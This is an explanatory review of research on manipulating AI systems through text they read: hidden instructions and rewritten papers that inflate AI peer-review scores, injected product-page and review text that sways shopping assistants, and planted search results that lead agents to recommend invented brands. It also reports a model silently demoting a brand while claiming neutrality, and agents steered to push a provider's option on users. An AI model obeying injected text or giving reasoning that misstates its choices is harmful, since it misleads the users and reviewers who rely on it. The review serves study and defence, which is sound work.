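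Collu and colleagues also designed stronger prompts and tested them on 26 papers that ICLR had rejected in 2024. They report that the prompts generally succeeded against GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Success against Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 depended much more on tailoring the text to the model, though combining several prompts could partly compensate for not knowing which model the reviewer used. Some prompts still worked when disguised, which is another reason to treat the count from a keyword search like Lin's as a minimum.

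*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), the most recent comparison of models, tested 12 of them on papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference. With the Gemini models and GPT-4o-mini, hidden text moved 65% to 76% of low-scoring papers above the acceptance threshold. The GPT-5 family was far more resistant, and it also gave lower scores when there was no hidden text. GPT-5.4 rated papers lower than human reviewers had, whereas the Gemini, Qwen and Llama families rated them higher, by up to 2.4 points.

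### Telling the reviewer to look for hidden text

Zhou and colleagues tested a simple defence on DeepSeek, telling the model to search each paper for manipulative instructions before scoring its scientific content. The defence lowered the attacked papers' average score from 10.00 to 7.27, close to the original 7.06, and the model detected the hidden text in 99 of 100 papers.

The average hides many wrong scores because the high and low errors partly cancelled out. Twenty-five papers still scored more than 1.5 points above their clean ratings, and 17 scored more than 1.5 points below them, as if the model had penalized them. Splitting the job into two model calls worked better. The first call found the hidden text, the software deleted it, and the second call scored the cleaned paper. This version caught 97 of the 100 attacks and left three papers with inflated scores and none with deflated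 ones.

The researchers then tested the first version of the defence with an adaptive attack, using prompts written to evade detection. The model detected only 24 of 100 attacks, and the average rating rose to 8.11. The number of papers with inflated scores rose only from 25 to 30, so much of the increase in the average must come from the drop in deflated scores, from 17 to one. The 99% detection rate against the old prompts had overstated how well the defence worked, since 25 papers still received inflated scores. Zhou and colleagues report no adaptive attack on the two-step version.

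### The same science with a better score

Searching for hidden text doesn't help if an author can raise the score with visible text. Three studies from May and June 2026 tested whether this is possible by rewriting papers without changing the experiments.

Baumann and colleagues used the simplest method, which they call "paper laundering". They gave a model the full text of a paper and an AI review of it, asked for one rewrite, and compared the AI scores before and after. They tested 60 ICLR papers with every combination of four sets of instructions, two rewriting models and three reviewing models. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a 10-point scale, at a cost of about 25 cents per paper.

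Most of the rewriting model's edits were stylistic, but some added interpretations that the experiments did not support. Part of the gain may therefore come from invented claims, a form of data injection. One of the four sets of instructions also told the model to manipulate the reviewer. The survey by Wang and colleagues slightly oversimplifies the result by describing it as the effect of rewriting without changing the scientific content.

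*No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026) limited the changes more strictly. The system could not change data, tables, figures, equations or proofs. It could rephrase the methods and results as long as the facts stayed the same, and it could rewrite the abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion without adding unsupported claims. It revised each paper for up to eight rounds, reading new AI reviews after each round and keeping only the versions that did better. The collection held more than 500 recent manuscripts.

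Scores rose by an average of 1.21 points across three reviewing models, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, and 75.1% of attacks succeeded in raising the score by at least one point. Most papers started in the rejection range, and some rose to borderline acceptance. Local polishing and tidier tables had little effect. The larger gains came from changing how the reviewer understood the paper, for instance by presenting earlier research differently or discussing the results at greater length. Drawing attention to strengths worked reliably, but trying to explain away weaknesses often backfired. The models also sometimes treated a limitation as solved when the paper had only discussed it.

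The third study, *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), changed only the abstract, about 3.5% of the text. It mainly used 80 papers that conferences had rejected, half written by humans and half generated by AI. It tested three strategies: rephrasing the abstract without changing its meaning, writing a new one from a summary of the paper, and exaggerating the paper's contribution. For each paper, it compared eight AI reviews of the original with eight of the altered version.

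When the best of the three strategies was counted for each paper, the average rating rose for more than 60% of papers. Chance alone would raise it for up to half of papers with one strategy, and for more with three. About 38% of papers met the stricter measure of success, a statistically significant increase. Chance would produce at most about 14% with three tries at the usual 5% threshold (1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14), so most of these successes are probably real. The average gains in the successful cases were 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. They can't be compared directly with the 1.21 points in Yang and colleagues' study, which is an average over all papers.

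People may disagree about whether improving an abstract is manipulation, just as they may about rewriting a truthful product page until models favour it. Wang and colleagues suggest asking whether a revision improves the work or makes it easier to assess, or only changes the reviewer's judgement. A new account of earlier research might do either. Li and colleagues' exaggerated abstracts clearly fail this test, but their faithful rewrites are harder to condemn. Still, a gain of more than a point from unchanged evidence is worrying, because the score is meant to measure mainly the evidence.

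According to Wang and colleagues, Dycke and Gurevych (2026) took 133 accepted papers and made 391 versions in which a critical step of the reasoning no longer held and 540 with harmless edits. The AI reviewers' scores did not differ significantly between the two groups. If AI reviewers overlook broken reasoning but respond to a new introduction, authors have an incentive to work on the introduction.

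There is hardly any evidence that such manipulation has changed a real decision. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis of ICLR 2024 by Russo Latona and colleagues (2025), which found that receiving an AI-assisted review was associated with a 3.1 percentage point higher chance of acceptance, or 4.9 points for borderline papers. That study had to infer which reviewers had used AI, and it concerns the general leniency of AI reviews, not manipulation by authors. Still, it suggests that a generous AI review can matter when the decision is close.

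### Rules for authors and reviewers

Conferences now commonly forbid authors to hide instructions in their papers. ICML lists prompt injection and collusion among the abuses of peer review that it punishes with "cascading desk rejections" (a desk rejection is a rejection without a full review). AISTATS, a conference on statistics and AI, treats hidden requests for favourable reviews as misconduct, according to Wang and colleagues. Conferences generally still allow authors to rewrite a paper with AI. ICML, for example, lets them use language models for writing if they take responsibility for the result.

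Conferences disagree much more about how reviewers may use language models. For its 2026 conference, ICML assigned each reviewer to one of two policies. Policy A forbade any use of language models. Policy B allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper and polish a review. For example, ICML's *LLM Policy* lets these reviewers submit the paper to a model that protects its privacy. Reviewers who broke their assigned policy risked having their own papers rejected.

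ICLR permits reviewers to use language models but holds them responsible for the result. In a statement about its 2026 conference, ICLR said that reviewers who posted very poor reviews with false claims or invented references would face consequences, including the rejection of their own submissions. NeurIPS 2026 forbade reviewers to upload papers to chatbots but allowed them to use chatbots for background research. It also ran a voluntary experiment that randomly assigned reviewers to work with or without a model's help.

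Publishers were just as divided when Lin checked their rules in July 2025. Elsevier prohibited AI in peer review, citing confidentiality and the need for human expertise, while Springer Nature and Wiley allowed limited use if reviewers disclosed it. Lin also cites a 2024 study of the 100 leading medical journals, of which 46% prohibited AI in peer review, 32% allowed limited use and 22% gave no guidance.

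### Conferences that hide their own instructions

ICML's organisers enforced Policy A with the kind of trap that Lin had described. They compiled 170,000 phrases that did not favour the author, drew two at random for each paper, and hid an instruction in the file telling any language model to include both in its review. The chance of drawing a particular pair was less than one in ten billion, so a human reviewer would almost never use both by accident.

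In March 2026, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues reported in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that 795 reviews by 506 people had broken Policy A. A human checked every case, partly to make sure the reviewer had not simply mentioned finding the hidden text. The organisers deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because the reviewer responsible for each had broken the policy. They also removed 51 reviewers who had used a model for more than half their reviews.

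The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews at the conference, but that total includes reviews under Policy B, which allowed some use of AI. The rate among reviewers who had promised not to use AI must be higher. The trap also missed many offenders, since it worked mainly on those who uploaded the file and copied the answer. Reviewers could avoid detection by removing the instruction or editing the text, and the method was publicly known for almost the whole review period.

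Agarwal and colleagues tested the method shortly before the submission deadline and found that most leading models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. This is evidence that models in early 2026 still often obeyed text hidden in a document, at least when it asked for something harmless. The trap depends on the same weakness that dishonest authors exploit. If developers train their models to ignore all such text, conferences will lose this way of catching reviewers.

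NeurIPS used hidden instructions later in 2026, and some reviewers objected. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer argued that a trap that assumes bad faith damages the trust that reviewing depends on. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, said researchers there had shown "overwhelming support" because they were tired of reviews copied from AI.

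Auer also said that he initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had added the hidden instruction, which became visible when he converted the paper to another format. He changed his mind only after finding hidden text in a second paper and reading about it online. The NeurIPS committee said it was telling reviewers who reported the prompts not to penalise the papers, but a reviewer who found a prompt and didn't report it could still have rejected an honest author's work.

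## Product recommendations that are promoted or suppressed

When a shopper asks an AI assistant for a good coffee machine, it usually recommends a few. It picks them after reading product pages, which sellers write, and reviews, which sellers can influence. Since 2024, experiments have repeatedly shown that a seller's text can get a product onto that list. Some newer models instead drop a product when they find text ordering them to recommend it.

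### The first experiments

Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, gave Meta's open model Llama-2 a catalogue of ten invented coffee machines and asked for an affordable one. The model almost never recommended one of the machines, which was priced at $199. The researchers then ran a program that used the model's internal calculations to find a string of mostly meaningless text, and added that text to the machine's entry. With the text added, the machine came first in most of 200 runs, and one answer printed in the paper described it as relatively inexpensive.

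The effect depended on the order of the products in the catalogue. When the researchers shuffled them, the text raised the machine's rank in only about 40% of runs. For a second machine, which cost $89 and usually came second, shuffling cancelled the benefit, since the text hurt about as often as it helped. Text that the program had fitted to many orders worked better for both machines.

Two months later, *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2024) tested injected text on real manufacturers' pages for eight products in each of 50 categories. The researchers tried to promote whichever product the model ranked lowest. The injected text raised it by an average of 3.4 places on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 5.0 on GPT-4 Turbo and 6.0 on Llama 3 70B. The text written for GPT-4 Turbo also raised the product by 2.9 places on a model from the AI search company Perplexity,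 which fetched the altered pages from a web server. The researchers supplied the addresses, so the model didn't have to find the pages.

They also rewrote each page to describe a different product, to separate the effect of the product's name from that of the page. GPT-4 Turbo's ranking depended heavily on the name and only slightly on the page. Yet an injected instruction on the same page moved products by five places. A seller with an unknown brand could therefore gain much more from an injected instruction than from an honest description.

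In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) attacked live services, including Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They put pages for invented cameras on their own website. After they hid an instruction on one page, Bing recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as a comparable one. Without the attack, Bing had always recommended both, so the whole advantage came from recommending the rival less often. In another test, invented cameras competed with real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. The instruction raised the invented cameras' recommendation rate from 34.0% to 59.4%, just above the real cameras' 57.9%.

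Nestaas and colleagues also tested plugins, outside services that a model can call. By changing a plugin's description, they made a model choose it up to 7.2 times as often as a comparable rival. Ordinary praise in the description had too little effect, but wild exaggeration worked without any instruction to the model.

In most of the search tests, the user's question named the researchers' website, because their pages ranked too low to appear in an ordinary search. In one test, the researchers avoided this problem by putting an instruction in a footnote on their group's GitHub page, which already ranked highly. Perplexity and OpenAI's GPT-4o then called that page the most reliable source about the group. Bing Copilot and Perplexity often failed to cite the group's main website, although it was the top search result. Microsoft acknowledged the problem and said it was building more protection.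 All the models in these three studies are now obsolete.

### Why every seller might cheat

If manipulation works for one seller, competitors have a reason to copy it. Nestaas and colleagues asked Bing and Perplexity to choose among four competing products and varied how many of the four product pages contained an attack. A seller got more recommendations by attacking, whatever the other sellers did. But when all four attacked, each got fewer than when none did, which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma.

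Suppose the assistant often recommends more than one chair supplier. The table gives invented percentages for how many of its answers recommend Ashby and how many recommend Brill.

| | Brill is honest | Brill manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| Ashby is honest | Ashby 80, Brill 80 | Ashby 30, Brill 95 |
| Ashby manipulates | Ashby 95, Brill 30 | Ashby 50, Brill 50 |

Ashby gains 15 points by manipulating if Brill is honest, and 20 if Brill manipulates too. Brill faces the same choice, so both manipulate and end up at 50 points instead of 80.

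In a fixed ranking, such as that of the ten job applicants, the gains shrink as more people inject text, but any place one person loses goes to someone else. A shopping assistant can recommend several products or none, so sellers as a group can lose. Claude 3 Opus, working through Perplexity, often made no recommendation when it encountered several attacks. In the plugin test, Claude normally chose a neutral news service that combined many sources. A single attacking news provider could displace that service, but when several attacked, Claude returned to the neutral service or chose none.

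The experiment leaves out what a seller might lose if caught, such as its place on a shopping platform or its customers' trust. Even so, companies have already tried to bias assistants in their favour. The argument also assumes that an attack helps the seller who makes it, which is no longer true on some newer models.

### An instruction that backfires

In *The Injection Paradox*, Paeng (2026) gave seven models 40 Korean-language documents about wireless earbuds from nine brands and asked for a ranked recommendation. The target was a pair of Edifier earbuds with good specifications but a little-known brand name. Without the documents, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 never recommended the pair in 100 runs each, so its chances depended on the documents' contents. Four of the 40 documents covered Edifier, and Paeng altered one of them.

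One version of the altered document contained only a hidden instruction to recommend the earbuds. Another contained no instruction but added emotional praise, signs of being up to date and an unfounded claim to be number one. A third version combined all of these with a sensational opening and was three times as long. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the target reached the top two.

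| Model | Runs per version | Unaltered | Persuasion only | Instruction only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 17 | 24 | 40 | 67 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 14 | 37 | 12 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50 | 26 | 70 | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 | 54 | 66 | 8 | 0 |

The instruction more than doubled the target's rate on GPT-4o-mini and also raised it on newer OpenAI models, but it cut the rate on Opus from 54% to 8%. When Paeng combined the instruction with a longer document, the rate on GPT-5.4 rose from 24% to 82%.

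None of the Claude models refused to answer. Sonnet and Opus returned rankings that would have looked ordinary to a shopper, with other brands in Edifier's place.

A model that detects such an instruction could ignore it and still use the rest of the document, which should leave Edifier near 54% on Opus. It could also ignore the whole document. To measure the effect of losing the document, Paeng replaced it with a review of a brand outside the study, and Edifier's rate on Opus fell to 28%. With the combined version, the rate was 0%, although the same three unaltered documents about Edifier were present both times. Opus had apparently given those documents less weight too, so Edifier would have done better without the altered document.

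Paeng's comparison uses the combined version, which also changed the document's length and style, so the version with only the instruction gives a cleaner result. On Opus, that version lowered Edifier from 54% to 8%. Removing the document lowered it only to 28%, so 26 of the 46 points match the loss of the document and the other 20 are an extra penalty. Chance would produce a gap as large as those 20 points about once in 50 times. On Sonnet, the instruction left Edifier at 8%, the same as removing the document did, so it cancelled the document's value but did no further measurable harm.

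In a further test, Paeng had Opus state whether each document contained an injection before ranking the products. Opus detected the injection in every run, and in 96% of runs it wrote that it would judge the products on their merits. Edifier still reached the top two in only 4% of runs, compared with 72% when Opus reasoned step by step about unaltered documents. Opus's stated reasoning therefore poorly predicted how it treated the brand.

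Warnings about manipulation raised Edifier's recommendation rate on Opus from 8% to between 12% and 20%. Telling the model to judge earbuds on features such as battery life and noise cancelling, with no mention of injections, raised it to 36%. The same advice brought the rate on Sonnet back up to 22%. Paeng concludes that no measure restored the original rate, but 50 runs are too few to distinguish 22% from Sonnet's normal 26%, so the conclusion is well supported only for Opus.

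### How general the effect is

All these results concern one product category in one language, and the larger Claude models had only 50 runs per version. Zero recommendations in 50 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. The drop on Opus is far too large to be chance. The drop on Sonnet from 26% to 8% is less certain, because Paeng made many comparisons and did not correct for them here.

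Paeng repeated the experiment with Apple and Samsung earbuds, using the combined version. On Opus, Apple's rate fell from 76% to 42%, a clear effect. Samsung's fell from 34% to 20%, which could be chance, and Paeng estimates that confirming a drop of that size would take about 160 runs. On Sonnet, Apple's rate fell and Samsung's rose, but chance could explain both changes. Paeng did not test whether an instruction alone would suppress either brand.

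Haiku was an exception. The instruction made no clear difference to Edifier on that model, and the combined version raised all three brands by 9 to 34 points.

Paeng attributes the suppression to safety training, particularly Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on a written set of principles. On this account, the model has learned to treat injected instructions as violations, and it penalizes the brand as well as the document that contains them. The penalty does not seem to extend to the whole collection, because an injection in an Apple document left Edifier's rate about the same.

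The experiment can't show that training is the cause, because Claude and GPT models differ in their data, size and design as well as in their safety training. Paeng counts Haiku among the Claude models trained by Constitutional AI, yet Haiku showed no suppression, and Paeng acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of training from that of size. A direct test would compare versions of one model that differ only in their safety training. It is also uncertain whether the model distrusts the brand, since it might just avoid documents that share certain words with the suspicious one.

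### Harming a competitor

If an instruction can hurt the brand it promotes, a rival could plant one on purpose. For example, Corran could publish a fake review of Ashby's chairs that contains a crude order to recommend Ashby. Ashby's own pages would be unchanged, so the company would struggle to find out why an assistant had stopped recommending it.

Paeng presents this only as a possibility. The models received all 40 documents directly, whereas Corran would first have to get the fake review into an assistant's search results. Corran would also need to know which models buyers use. Based on the earbud results for the instruction alone, the fake review would make Ashby lose 46 points with buyers who use Opus 4.6 and gain 23 points with those who use GPT-4o-mini. If every buyer used one of these two models, the review would hurt Ashby on average only if more than a third of them used Opus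 (46q = 23(1 − q) gives q = 1/3). A seller who injects text in its own favour likewise risks losing points if too many buyers use models that respond as Opus did.

An attacker can also hurt rivals more directly. Nestaas and colleagues put an instruction on a web page telling Bing to cite an invented newspaper and none of its competitors. It worked at most 25% of the time, far less often than an instruction on the promoted product's own page. But in 80% of the successful attacks, Bing did not mention the page that contained the instruction, so the newspaper could plausibly have denied any involvement.

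Penalising a seller for manipulative text would discourage cheating, but it is fair only if the seller wrote the text, which a model usually can't tell from the document. *SCI-Defense* (2026), a proposal for protecting shopping platforms, therefore says that a defence should stop attacks, leave honest sellers alone and give a specific reason for each demotion, so that the platform can notify the seller and the seller can appeal. Opus replaced Edifier without saying so, which left the brand with nothing to appeal against.

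### What a persuasive sentence is worth

Sellers can avoid the penalty by leaving out the instruction. In the earbud experiment, persuasion alone raised Edifier's rate from 26% to 70% on Sonnet and from 14% to 37% on Haiku. Caville and colleagues edited single web pages in several ways and got their chosen business to first place in 62 of 124 trials on Haiku 4.5 and the newer Sonnet 5.

Altered web pages can lead models to recommend products that don't exist. In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) rewrote web pages about 225 real products to describe fake ones. One altered page led models to recommend the fake product in up to 27% of cases, and altering the top three pages raised the maximum to 73.8%. All twelve models were vulnerable, especially in categories where they had little stable knowledge of the real products. Reasoning did not help, and it often produced made-up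 evidence that the fake product was popular.

These success rates are a poor measure of a claim's strength once the claim wins almost every time. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured strength in money instead. They showed a model two matched products, added one sentence to the description of one, and raised that product's price in steps. The sentence's price-equivalent is the smallest price increase, as a percentage of the other product's price, at which the model picks the product in at most half of trials. For a $130 pair of headphones, a price-equivalent of 13% means the sentence offsets a price difference of about $17.

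The full study covers 113,472 trials with headphones and coffee machines. The table gives price-equivalents, in percent, for headphones on three of the models.

| Added sentence | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3-70B | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-seller with over 10,000 customers | 12.9 | 13.4 | 1.8 |
| Top best-seller with over 100,000 customers | 21.4 | 15.1 | 8.0 |
| Recommended by experts | 19.8 | 14.0 | 1.6 |
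| Few left in stock | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| A neutral fact | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |

At equal prices, GPT-4o picked the product with the added sentence nearly every time, whether the sentence claimed 10,000 customers or stated a neutral fact. An ordinary success rate would have made the two sentences look equally effective, although one was worth about six times as much as the other.

Sonnet's figures are low because it switched to the cheaper product after a very small price rise, not because it ignored the claims. At equal prices, every model in the comparison chose the product with an expert's recommendation at least three quarters of the time. Unlike Sonnet, Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing some products at more than double the price, mainly because it hardly responded to price.

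The researchers treated every sentence as true, so the study is more about advertising than injection. A person might also reasonably pay extra for a product that 10,000 others have bought, but a false claim would look the same to the model and earn the same premium. GPT-4o gave less weight to irrelevant claims. For a coffee machine, a recommendation from audio experts earned a premium of only 1.9%, compared with 21.6% for one from experts in the right field, but the model had no way to check whether the experts existed.

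Real shoppers rarely have to choose between two almost identical products, and other evidence would usually weaken the effect of one sentence. GPT-4o is also an old model as of late 2026. The percentages are more useful for comparing claims than for predicting how much a seller could overcharge.

### Praise in customer reviews

Sellers can also influence an assistant through reviews, which shoppers may trust more than a product page. For *ANTIDOTE*, Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026) collected 2,085 products in 20 categories, with 131,459 reviews, from the Chinese shopping sites JD and Taobao. In a sample of the reviews, only about 20% of the text described a concrete feature of the product or service. Empty praise is hard to spot because genuine reviews also contain a lot of it.

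For each category, the researchers took the product that a model ranked last and added a sentence of generic praise to some of its reviews. The more reviews they altered, the higher the product rose in the rankings of both GPT-5.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5. They then tried invented claims about features. The table shows how many places the product gained.

| Share of its reviews altered | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 with defence | Qwen3.5 | Qwen3.5 with defence |
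|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13 | 10 | 18 | 12 |
| 60% | 28 | 13 | 33 | 14 |
| 100% | 40 | 14 | 44 | 16 |

The lists averaged about 52 products, so a gain of 40 places would move the last product to around twelfth. Some of the smaller gains may be due to chance, but chance wouldn't produce a steady increase to 40 places.

Hou and colleagues' defence has a model extract only claims about concrete features and merge those that mean the same thing. Each distinct claim then counts once, however many reviews repeat it. With this defence, generic praise in every review moved the product by only two places. Invented claims in a fifth of the reviews still raised it by 10 to 12 places, because the defence doesn't check whether claims are true. Repeating them further added little.

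The defence also discards honest information. The ranking model receives the same evidence whether one buyer or 500 report that a kettle leaks. A better system might count independent buyers, but it would then need a way to recognise fake ones.

No ordinary seller can edit every review of a product. The result for 20% of reviews is more realistic, since products in the collection had 63 reviews on average, and 20% of that is about 13. A seller would probably have to buy new reviews instead of altering old ones, and the experiment did not test added reviews.

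### Steering the buyer's own assistant

All these experiments count an attack as successful when the model recommends the product, but the seller earns nothing until the buyer agrees. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this last step in October. They used proactive agents, which make suggestions without waiting for a separate request each time and can draw on a user's notes, preferences and history. The researchers examined whether the provider of a product or service, who has no access to that information, could still get the agent to use it on the provider's behalf.

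GPT-5 acted as the assistant in three existing test environments, and six models, including GPT-5, each played the user. Each simulated user faced 144 cases per environment, covering decisions such as purchases, travel and software. The assistant could propose one of three options. The provider controlled only some text attached to its own option. This text contained no information about the user, only general instructions to keep the option in focus, connect it to what the assistant knew about the user and offer help with the next steps. The attack succeeded only if the user explicitly approved the provider's option.

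| Environment | Approved with neutral text | Approved with injected text |
|---|---|---|
| PARE | 9.5% | 86.9% |
| TGL | 15.9% | 62.8% |
| ProPerSim | 27.0% | 60.6% |

In PARE, where GPT-5 played the user, the personal reasons had the largest effect on approval. Telling the agent to focus on the option raised approval from 12% to 44%. Also telling it to give personal reasons raised approval to 80%, and all three instructions together raised it to 88%. When the agent offered help but was not told to give personal reasons, it recommended the option in 98% of cases, but the user approved it in only 34%.

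Part of the increase in PARE probably comes from better advice. With neutral text, the assistant almost never connected an option to the user's notes, and users turned down most of its proposals. All three options met the user's core requirements, so giving personal reasons for every option might have raised approval for all of them. ProPerSim gives a fairer comparison because its assistant already received the user's history. Approval there still more than doubled, although the 34-point gain was the smallest of the three comparisons.

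Users approved the provider's option less often when it was worse and more expensive than its rivals, but the attack still succeeded in some of those cases in every environment. The researchers did not test options that failed the user's basic requirements.

Another test used 25 longer conversations in which the provider wanted the user to do something such as attend an event or take on unpaid work. The agent supported the provider's goal at some point in 92% of the attacked conversations, compared with 32% of the clean ones. Full approval rose from two conversations to six, which could be chance. After a user resisted, the agent's next reply supported the goal 31% of the time with the attack and 21% without it. Language models played all the users, and people might be harder to persuade or might trust their own assistant more.

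## Agents that search the web and write recommendations

In most of the shopping experiments, the researchers gave the model a fixed set of documents. A search agent instead chooses its own queries, reads some of the results, often searches again and then writes an answer. Deep-research agents, the most thorough kind, may run dozens of searches for one report. Even this much reading may not protect the user. A dishonest page has to compete with many honest ones, but an attacker can write several pages, and an agent may keep returning to the same few.

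### Planted search results

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, June 2026) introduced a test called SearchGEO. GEO stands for generative engine optimisation, the practice of writing web content so that AI systems cite or recommend it. The researchers wrote 44 questions, 11 each on health, finance, law and consumer technology, such as which password manager to use. For each question, they prepared a reference answer and invented a brand for the attacker to promote.

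Thirteen models answered every question seven times, once with clean search results and once under each of six attacks. Each search returned ten results from a stored copy of real Google results. In an attack, planted pages replaced the top result or the top three. The agent's first search always returned the planted pages, so the design assumes that the attacker has already got them to the top of the list. If a later search differed enough from the original question, the agent received clean results from the live web.

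A language model then judged whether each answer recommended the invented brand, counting hedged recommendations. After the researchers corrected one judging error, none of the 572 clean answers recommended the brand, so the planted results account for every recommendation of it.

Two of the attacks hid text in a page's code, where human visitors would not see it. One gave the agent an instruction and the other stated a false fact in the brand's favour. A third attack put the claim in the short summary under a search result and left the page itself neutral. The fourth imitated a single authoritative source, such as a research institution. The fifth planted three sources of different kinds, such as a news article and a forum discussion, that all recommended the brand without mentioning one another. In the sixth, the three sources formed a chain in which a supposed authority made the claim,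 a review cited the authority, and a forum post cited both.

The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over all 13 models and for four of them.

| Attack | All 13 models | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hidden false fact | 2.4 | 18.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Misleading summary | 1.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
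| One false authority | 14.2 | 27.3 | 22.7 | 18.2 | 0.0 |
| Apparent agreement | 24.8 | 72.7 | 34.1 | 27.3 | 2.3 |
| Citation chain | 37.2 | 65.9 | 61.4 | 29.5 | 2.3 |
| All six attacks | 13.4 | 31.4 | 20.1 | 12.5 | 0.8 |

The hidden instruction worked twice in 572 attempts, while the citation chain worked more than 200 times. The comparison is cleanest for Gemini 3 Flash, because the hidden instruction and the hidden fact were in the same places on the same pages. The instruction worked on one of the 44 questions and the fact on eight. Chen and colleagues conclude that developers have trained models to recognise and refuse instructions in web pages, but that this training does little against false evidence.

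That seems right for these models. But the 0.3% comes from one style of hidden instruction that nobody adapted to the models' defences, so it is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could achieve with instructions.

The citation chain's success rate also varied with the subject of the question, from 66% of cases on consumer technology to 42% on law, 23% on health and 18% on finance. A possible explanation is that models know more about established medicines and funds than about the many small companies that sell privacy software, but the experiment did not test this.

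### Why false agreement is persuasive

It is reasonable to trust a claim more when several sources make it, provided they are independent. Suppose a school thinks an unknown chair supplier has a one in ten chance of being good, so the odds are 1 to 9. Suppose also that an honest reviewer is four times as likely to recommend a good supplier as a bad one. Each independent recommendation then multiplies the odds by four:

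odds after n independent recommendations = (1/9) × 4ⁿ

Three such recommendations give odds of 64 to 9, or about 88%. If two of the reviewers repeated the first, the odds rise only to 4 to 9, or about 31%. If Corran wrote all three reviews, they would have appeared however bad its chairs were, and the school should keep its estimate at 10%. An agent that sees three recommendations has to work out which of these cases it is in, and it may find little in the text of the pages to help it do so.

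When Chen and colleagues showed Gemini 3 Flash one, two and three different sources, the invented brand won 39%, 55% and 77% of the time. Two or three copies of the same false authority worked no better than one. Extra copies also push genuine results off the list, so the rise must come mainly from sources that appear to be separate. This test covered only Gemini 3 Flash, the most vulnerable of the 13 models.

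The agents also failed to discount sources that openly depended on one another. In a citation chain, the review and the forum post add nothing to the authority they cite, but the chain worked better than three unconnected sources on nine of the 13 models and equally well on two. The unconnected sources worked slightly better on the other two, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Agents can also create false agreement among themselves. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), several agents drew conclusions from one shared feed. They accepted a rumour more than half the time, even when the final decision came from a majority vote or from a judge with access to the original material. Their explanations seemed to support the rumour independently, but all relied on the same unverified connection. The paper proposes that agents pass on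 a record of which evidence supports each conclusion and which connections an agent has added, so that later agents can tell whether a claim has been confirmed or only repeated.

### Models that change places

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the invented brand in SearchGEO's 264 attacked cases, while Gemini 3 Flash recommended it in 31.4%. The two most resistant models seem to have resisted in different ways. Sonnet flagged planted results as possibly coordinated and answered from the other results. GPT-5.4-mini averaged only 1.4 searches per question, which suggests that it relied more on information from its training. Searching more did not always prevent the attack from working. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 4.9 searches and still recommended the brand in 9.1% of cases.

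A test by Luo and Chen nearly reverses SearchGEO's ranking of models by vulnerability. When they altered the top three pages about real products, Sonnet 4.6 recommended the fake product 49.8% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash, the most vulnerable model in SearchGEO, was the most resistant of the twelve models they tested, recommending the fake product 13.3% of the time.

Differences in the planted material may explain part of the reversal. Luo and Chen's main attack kept real web pages and changed little except the product's name. SearchGEO's planted pages were new text, mostly written by a language model and then edited by people. When Luo and Chen also tried wholly invented pages, Sonnet was the only model that recommended fewer fakes. Sonnet may be good at recognising invented pages but much worse at noticing a false name in a real one. The tests also differ in language, subject and whether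 the model can search again, so a buyer shouldn't choose a model based on either score.

Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, tested newer models in September. Their agents searched a collection of 72,039 real pages and 770 planted ones, and could open any result. Each planted page promoted an invented brand at one of three levels: a bare claim, a natural-looking guide or review, or a page with apparent support such as ratings and certificates. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent recommended the brand, counting only runs in which it came across the brand.

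| Model | Bare claim | Natural-looking | Apparent support | Bare claim, with caution prompt | Natural-looking, with caution prompt | Apparent support, with caution prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7 | 38.6 | 51.6 | 17.2 | 19.6 | 33.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3 | 47.6 | 46.8 | 33.3 | 49.2 | 42.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5 | 32.3 | 35.9 | 10.9 | 24.2 | 18.8 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 59.4 | 63.8 | 65.1 | 54.7 | 51.7 | 46.8 |

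The percentages imply only about 60 runs per entry, so gaps of ten points could be due to chance. Even so, strong models from mid-2026 clearly still recommend brands that don't exist. The researchers counted even "worth considering" as a recommendation, which raises the rates, though a shopper may well act on that phrase.

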